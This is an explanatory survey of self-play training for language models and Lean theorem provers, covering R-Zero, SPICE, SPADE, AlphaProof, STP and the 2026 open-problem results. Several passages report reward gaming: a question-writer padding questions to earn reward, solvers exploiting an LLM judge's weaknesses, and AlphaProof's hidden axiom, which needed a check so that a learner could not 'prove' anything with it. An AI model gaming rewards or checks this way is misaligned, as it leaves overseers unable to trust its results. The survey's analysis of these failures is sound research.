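Training can reduce variety further. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, tracked R-Zero's questions and found that a measure of varied wording fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It later recovered only because the questions became much longer, and longer questions contain more distinct word pairs. The extra length also made the questions harder to answer, so the proposer could get its reward by making them wordier instead of mathematically deeper.

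Gains from repeated self-training often fade after about three rounds. Yu, Mou and colleagues report an experiment in which two Qwen2.5-Math models repeatedly trained on a selection of their own answers. By the third round, the 1.5B model's score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the 7B model's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds added little or lowered the scores.

Some models can keep improving beyond three rounds. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains models that handle images as well as text, without outside examples. Its 8B model's score in visual mathematics rose from 50.7 to 54.1 per cent in three rounds, and the model's average accuracy was still rising after five.

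### Why this is not model collapse

These failures resemble "model collapse", which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a model, trained a second model on the first one's output, and repeated the process. Rare events disappeared first, and later models produced narrower and less accurate text.

A simple case shows why. Suppose each generation estimates the spread of a bell curve from n samples of the previous generation's curve, using the samples' average squared distance from their own mean. On average, the new variance is

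σ²(next) = (1 − 1/n) σ²

With 100 samples, each generation loses 1 per cent of the variance on average, so 37 per cent remains after 100 generations. The curve narrows because extreme values are missing from some samples and later generations can't recover them, even though no reward favours a narrower curve.

In self-play with rewards, the rewards select among the model's outputs. An independent verifier adds information in each round because it rejects mistakes that copying would pass on. A vote can select a wrong answer, and the error then spreads much faster than it would through random sampling. In *Survive or Collapse*, collapse took a few hundred steps and depended on which problems entered training, although the same base model wrote the problems in every case.

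In the main reply to Shumailov and colleagues, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that people usually keep old data when they add synthetic data. They showed in a simple statistical model that the error keeps growing if each generation's data replace the last's. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its original level. Experiments with language models gave similar results. Dohmatob and colleagues replied in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. The two results are compatible, since errors can stay bounded without continuing to shrink.

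R-Zero offers some evidence that combining self-generated and human-labelled problems helps. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 49.0 after training on human-labelled mathematics problems alone, and 51.3 when two rounds of R-Zero came first. Huang and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of problem from the start, which beat either kind alone but not the two in sequence.

### Documents, search and a little human data

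One remedy for bad labels is to take the answers from outside the model. In SPICE, which Bo Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, the proposer reads a document and writes a question whose answer is in it. The solver has to answer without the document. The proposer's reward for a valid question, as Yu, Liang and colleagues give it, is

r = exp(−(variance − 0.25)² / 0.02)

If each attempt counts as 1 or 0 and the solver's success rate is s, the variance is s(1 − s). The reward is the maximum of 1 for a question the solver gets right half the time, 0.28 for one it gets right 90 per cent of the time, and 0.04 for one it always gets right. The documents supply new subjects to ask about and facts the model may not know, but a document can be wrong, and the proposer can misread it.

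Search Self-Play (Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed collection with a search engine. The proposer searches for information and builds a question from what it finds. Before training on a question, the system checks that the model can answer it when given the relevant pages. This removes many questions whose supposed answer doesn't follow from the evidence.

Yu, Liang and colleagues instead gave R-Zero a small amount of human data, in a method called R-Few. The proposer sees between zero and five human examples each time it writes a question. The solver practises on both human and generated questions, choosing those it gets right 30 to 70 per cent of the time. They compared the average score on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning:

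| Method | Outside material in this training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | Documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few | About 2,300 human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few | About 11,600 human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 human examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

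With the larger model, R-Few did slightly better than General-Reasoner while using a twentieth of its examples. With the smaller model, R-Few did much worse than General-Reasoner and also trailed SPICE. The scores for SPICE and Absolute Zero come from an earlier paper, so small differences between rows may reflect how each team ran its tests. R-Few's questions stayed steady in length and variety, which suggests that the examples helped the proposer as well as the solver.

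### SPADE: writing whole environments

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended self-play from single questions to small interactive environments. The proposer, called the Environment Designer, writes its own simulator, a Python program that presents a situation, responds to each action and computes the reward. The program might be a word game that gives feedback after every guess, or an office database that the solver has to update with simulated tools.

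The designer also writes a hint for each environment, without giving away the answer. Much of its reward depends on how much the hint helps:

r = average reward with the hint − average reward without it

In one environment, the solver never succeeded without the hint and always succeeded with it, so r was 1. A hint doesn't help if the environment is impossible and isn't needed if it is easy. The team combined this measure with a separate reward for environments where the solver succeeds 40 to 60 per cent of the time.

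Each new environment draws on documents from a collection of 15,000 and on a memory of earlier environments that proved useful. The tests below used Qwen3-30B-A3B, and each score is an average over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and puzzles. For the versions of SPADE and the GPT-5.5 set, the scores come from the best point in training.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
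| None | 50.2 |
| SPADE | 58.3 |
| SPADE without documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE without memory | 53.2 |
| SPADE with an untrained designer and no memory | 40.5 |
| Fixed environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| Fixed environments built by people (RLVE) | 53.0 |

Without documents, the designer at one stage wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. The Vendi score per environment was 0.04 without documents and 0.68 with them. Adapting the environments to the solver also seems to matter, since GPT-5.5's fixed set drew on documents too but helped the model much less. The worst result shows that self-generated practice can harm a model, though the harm could have come from the untrained designer, the lack of a memory, or both.

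The gains were largest on puzzles resembling the training games. On one set of mathematical puzzles the score rose from 45.0 to 63.3, but on the 2025 AIME it rose only from 61.5 to 62.8. In a separate version for tool use, the score on one test of multi-step tasks rose from 62.0 to 75.9.

Running an environment shows that its code works, but not that the code matches the task in its instructions. If the designer misunderstands a physics formula, it can write the error into the reward, and a hint based on the same error will help the solver earn that reward. The external benchmarks suggest that such errors did not dominate, but can't rule them out.

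### Tasks without an exact answer

Checks of this kind are harder to find for writing or conversation. In Language Self-Play (Kuba and colleagues, 2025), one model both writes everyday instructions and responds to them. Many different responses can be good, so training needs a judge of quality, usually another language model.

Yu, Mou and colleagues tested such judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. Without further guidance, GPT-4o-Mini chose the better answer only 37 per cent of the time and GPT-5.1 54 per cent. Explicit criteria for each task raised these scores to 64 and 75 per cent. However, a solver that trains against such a judge has thousands of attempts to find the judge's remaining weaknesses.

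*J-Zero* (2026) trains the judge along with the proposer and solver instead of keeping it fixed. The judge might then learn to catch new tricks, but it can also drift with the other two. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) modifies R-Zero to use several solvers and to reward questions on which they disagree. Disagreement can expose a mistake that only one solver makes, but solvers from the same base model may share mistakes, just as nine attackers descended from one KataGo adversary kept to the same basic idea.

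### Starting without any text

All these systems begin with a pretrained model. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested what self-play can teach a network that starts with random weights and never trains on human data.

One network, the generator, writes short programs in a simple language with eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts. Every program runs without errors and produces a string of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). A second network, the learner, tries to predict each byte from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts text.

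Rewarding the generator for strings that are hard to predict would fail, because random bytes are as hard as possible and teach nothing. The reward instead measures whether a string would push the learner in the direction it has already been moving:

r = |⟨∇L(y), P ⊙ (θ_past − θ_now)⟩|

Here ∇L(y) describes how the learner's error on string y depends on its weights, θ_now is its current weights, θ_past is its weights from halfway through its training so far, and P rescales each weight as the training algorithm does. The highest rewards go to strings that extend patterns the learner has begun to learn, because strings it has mastered barely change the weights and random bytes change them in no consistent direction.

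By round 512, the generator had found programs that produce the Fibonacci numbers and sequences that follow quadratic and cubic formulas. Cowsik and colleagues found none of these among 164 million randomly generated programs. The learner also acquired some general skills. Given enough examples in its input, it could reverse a new string almost perfectly, although nobody had trained it on that task.

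More surprisingly, the learner became better at predicting real text, images, speech and music, and it improved along a regular curve as the researchers used more computation. Training on random programs produced much slower improvement. Artificial grammars, which people had designed to resemble the structure of language, still worked better for text and code. The researchers also used real text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so human data had a small influence even though the networks never trained on it.

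Cowsik and colleagues explain these results by dividing what a model learns into two kinds:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

L is the prediction error, E is the part of that error that no model can remove, and N is the size of the model. D_u is the amount of "universal" structure in its training data, such as repetition and nesting, which occurs in many kinds of data. D_c is the amount of "contingent" information, such as the words of English or the date of a battle. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Self-play can increase D_u without limit, but it does not change D_c.

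This proposed explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not measure the two kinds of information separately. The networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, compared with billions in the other models discussed here, so it is unknown how far the improvement would continue in larger ones. A much larger version might learn to predict the rhythm and repetition of English text very well, but it couldn't learn from its own programs that Paris is the capital of France.

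## Theorem provers trained with a proof checker

Theorems follow from axioms, so a system can discover new ones without observing the world. A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a proof exactly, and there is no limit to the number of problems a system can practise on. The remaining errors are in choosing what to prove. A formal statement may not mean what its author intended, and a program that invents its own theorems may come to produce pointless ones.

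### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. This example proves that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line states the theorem. The second assumes "P and Q" is true and names this assumption h. The third joins the two halves of h in the opposite order. Commands such as "intro" and "exact" are called tactics. After each one, Lean displays the current assumptions and what remains to be proved.

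Lean turns the tactics into a complete logical argument, and a part of the program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. A false theorem could pass only if the kernel had a bug or the axioms contradicted each other. But the kernel checks the proof only against the statement in the first line, so it can't detect whether someone meant to state a different theorem.

### AlphaProof: tree search in Lean

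*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that adapts AlphaZero's method to Lean. The current assumptions and goals replace the board position, and tactics replace moves. A network with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search tries the tactics in Lean.

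AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses, which favours short proofs. Some tactics split a goal into several subgoals, all of which need a proof. The value of such a split depends on its longest branch, so a split into subgoals that need 4 and 10 more steps is worth −10, while a split into two that need 7 each is worth −7. This encourages AlphaProof to divide problems evenly. The search gives priority to the subgoal that looks hardest, because the whole proof fails if any subgoal is left unproved.

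Training had four stages:

1. The network learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of computer code and mathematical text.
2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 individual steps from human proofs in Mathlib, a large library of mathematics in Lean.
3. A version of Google's language model Gemini translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with several different translations of each problem.
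4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted. Human proofs still supplied a tenth of its training examples.

The translation took about 100,000 days of computation on a single Google AI chip, more than the 80,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed. AlphaProof needed a supply of problems because mathematics has no single starting position like Go's empty board, from which self-play can reach every other position. During this reinforcement learning stage, AlphaProof searched and learned like AlphaZero but did not practise against itself, since it had no opponent and did not write its own exercises.

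The designers also had to prevent cheating. Lean lets users add axioms or leave gaps in a proof, and AlphaProof's training environment used a hidden axiom, which could close any goal, to set some subgoals aside temporarily. A learner that found a way to use this axiom could have "proved" anything, so a separate check tested whether each finished proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

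### When the translation is wrong

Before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Hubert and colleagues had Lean experts check the system's translations of 50 past Olympiad problems and 50 from the Putnam, an American university competition. The system translated 60 per cent of the Olympiad problems and 64 per cent of the Putnam problems correctly. Its success rate on the Olympiad problems was 81 per cent in algebra but only 33 per cent in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

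A translation can go wrong over a small detail. For example, a − b + b = a is true in ordinary arithmetic but becomes false in Lean if the translator declares a and b to be natural numbers, because Lean then rounds negative results up to zero. It computes 2 − 3 as 0, so 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3 instead of 2. A translation might also accidentally include two contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows.

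AlphaProof kept mistranslated problems in its training. A mistranslated problem is still a definite mathematical statement, and a proof or disproof of it is correct. Training dropped statements once AlphaProof had disproved them and gave low priority to those it could prove every time. Translation errors therefore wasted some effort but did not teach AlphaProof false mathematics, whereas a wrong label in R-Zero rewarded a wrong answer.

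The translation errors may still have affected what AlphaProof learned. Combinatorics was the worst subject for translation and also AlphaProof's worst subject in tests. AlphaProof may have had fewer good combinatorics problems to practice on, though these problems may be harder to express and prove in Lean.

Mistranslation matters much more when someone wants the answer to the original problem. Human translators make mistakes too, and Hubert and colleagues had to correct standard test sets that included false statements and contradictory assumptions.

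### Practising for a single problem

If a long search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof can train specifically for that problem. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of it, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. A copy of AlphaProof then practises on the variants and the original together, and what it learns from the easier variants may help it solve the original.

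This table gives the percentage of problems solved with different amounts of computation per problem. The Olympiad set has 258 past problems, excluding geometry, and the Putnam set has 189.

| Method | Computation per problem, on one chip | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Practice on variants | 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
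| Practice on variants | 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Practice on variants clearly helped, but the result in the last row took a thousand times as much computation as the 12-hour search. The table doesn't show how well search alone would have done with the same amount.

At the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved, but failed on the two combinatorics problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six problems.

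AlphaProof's practice at disproving statements helped with problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof. Gemini suggested 500 possible answers to each of these problems. AlphaProof disproved 99 per cent of the wrong answers to one problem and 98 per cent for another, but only 7 per cent for the hardest.

### STP: a model that writes its own theorems

AlphaProof used a fixed language model to write variants. In *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), a single model learns both to propose conjectures, or unproven statements, and to prove them.

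The usual alternative is expert iteration, in which a model attempts a fixed set of problems and trains on its successful proofs. Progress stalls when only hard problems are left. At one point in their experiments, Dong and Ma found only 131 correct proofs among 2.5 million attempts at the unsolved problems, but the model could prove at least 47 per cent of its own conjectures.

STP writes each conjecture by modifying a theorem it has already proved. In one case, it started from the fact that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, and produced the more general 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ. Training then favours conjectures that meet three conditions:

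- The model proves the conjecture at least once, but in no more than a quarter of its attempts.
- The proof uses a particular known result that the model was given along with the original theorem.
- The statement isn't too long for its proof. The program discards the fifth of the remaining conjectures with the shortest proofs relative to their length, because a complicated statement with a short proof is often contrived.

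The program also gives more weight to conjectures that resemble the unsolved problems, so that the model doesn't settle on one topic.

After 241 million attempted proofs, STP had proved 28.5 per cent of the roughly 89,000 statements in LeanWorkbook, a collection translated from ordinary language. The best earlier result, from another team's system, was 13.2 per cent. STP also did better than expert iteration starting from the same model, which is stronger evidence that the conjectures helped.

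The score looks low partly because many of the statements are impossible to prove. Dong and Ma checked 20 unproved statements by hand and found that 16 were accurate translations but only 7 were provable. At least nine were therefore accurate translations of faulty problems, such as ones with a missing assumption. If the sample is typical, a perfect prover would score only about 54 per cent, but the sample is so small that the true limit could be anywhere from 39 to 69 per cent.

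### Long theorems that teach nothing

A conjecture can be true, moderately difficult and still useless as practice. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found that such conjectures become a serious problem in long training runs. They started with 5,000 translated problems and removed those that a language model judged impossible because of translation errors, which left 3,323. They then used three copies of a 7-billion-parameter prover. For each unsolved problem, the first copy, the conjecturer, wrote a related but simpler one. The second, the solver, attempted both, and Lean checked the proofs. The third, the guide, scored how relevant and clearly stated the new problem was.

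If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts and the guide gives a score g between 0 and 1, the conjecturer's reward is

r = (1 − s) · g

The reward is zero if the solver never succeeds, or if the problem is among the easiest 30 per cent in the batch. If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, a clear, relevant problem with a score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.675, while a contrived one with a score of 0.2 gets 0.15.

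Without the guide, more than 80 per cent of the new theorems eventually had the form "A or B or C", compared with less than 10 per cent of the original problems. The new theorems' conclusions were also nearly ten times as long. An "or" statement is true if any one part is true, so the difficulty may lie mostly in finding the part to prove. The proofs Lean accepted were valid, but Lean doesn't check whether a theorem is worth proving. With the guide, the new problems kept about the same length and form as the originals.

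The guide improved the results much less than this contrast suggests. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's progress to estimate what share of the 3,323 problems it would eventually solve. The estimate was 67.1 per cent with the guide and 65.5 per cent without it. This 1.6-point benefit is small, given that they treat differences below 1.1 points with caution, but the version with the guide was ahead throughout training.

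Showing the conjecturer the unsolved problems mattered more. A conjecturer that had no guide and didn't see the unsolved problems wrote plenty of hard problems, but the solver did no better than with reinforcement learning on the original problems alone. An untrained conjecturer that did see the unsolved problems helped at first, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problems it wrote.

The solver can also stop the conjecturer from learning. With one common training method, the solver's attempts became so alike that it solved each problem either every time or never. The conjecturer then received a reward of zero for almost every new problem.

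The small model trained with the full method eventually solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter prover did with four attempts at each. But the small model had trained on these same problems for some 200 rounds, making eight attempts at each per round, so the result doesn't mean it is a better prover in general. Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems will require a guide that learns too, because the most useful practice problems will change as the solver improves.

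Other researchers are testing different rewards. *CompassPlay* (2026) uses the same 3,323 theorems but rewards a conjecture if training on it would change the solver in much the same way as training on a proof Lean has already accepted.

Some provers start without any human proofs. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes Minimo, which starts with a randomly initialized network and learns to pose and prove conjectures from the axioms of a chosen field. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) uses only three axioms and one rule of inference. It tests whether the theorems its agent discovers help a language model find other proofs. These settings are much simpler than the mathematics in Lean's library.

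### Open problems solved in 2026

AI systems now solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. A few years earlier, people had mocked such systems for failing to multiply numbers reliably.

In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems on which it said there had been "no progress on the main result for at least a decade" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It published Lean versions of the proofs. On 6 October it released results on 372 more problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000. OpenAI says that 63 per cent of the 372 were full solutions and another 27 per cent solved special cases. Only 78 of the 372 were counterexamples, which disprove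 a general claim with a single case, so most of the model's success didn't come from searching for exceptions. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

About 42 per cent of the October results came with complete Lean proofs. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This check can be much easier than reading the proof. One result, about the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has a 199-page paper. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Lean's standard definition of the function, so a mathematician needs to compare only those lines with the original problem.

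These proofs go beyond the mathematics in any training data, though many of their ingredients were already known. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques in the solutions to two problems "so different, they could not be farther apart". Leech and colleagues note that the zeta paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

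The evidence doesn't justify crediting all this to self-play. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that a single agent produced almost all the October results, each from a single prompt. That describes how OpenAI used the model, not how it learned. OpenAI researchers told Scientific American that they had trained their 2025 Olympiad model by reinforcement learning and then let it think for hours instead of minutes. Reinforcement learning can use problems written entirely by people, so this doesn't show that the model practised on problems it made itself.
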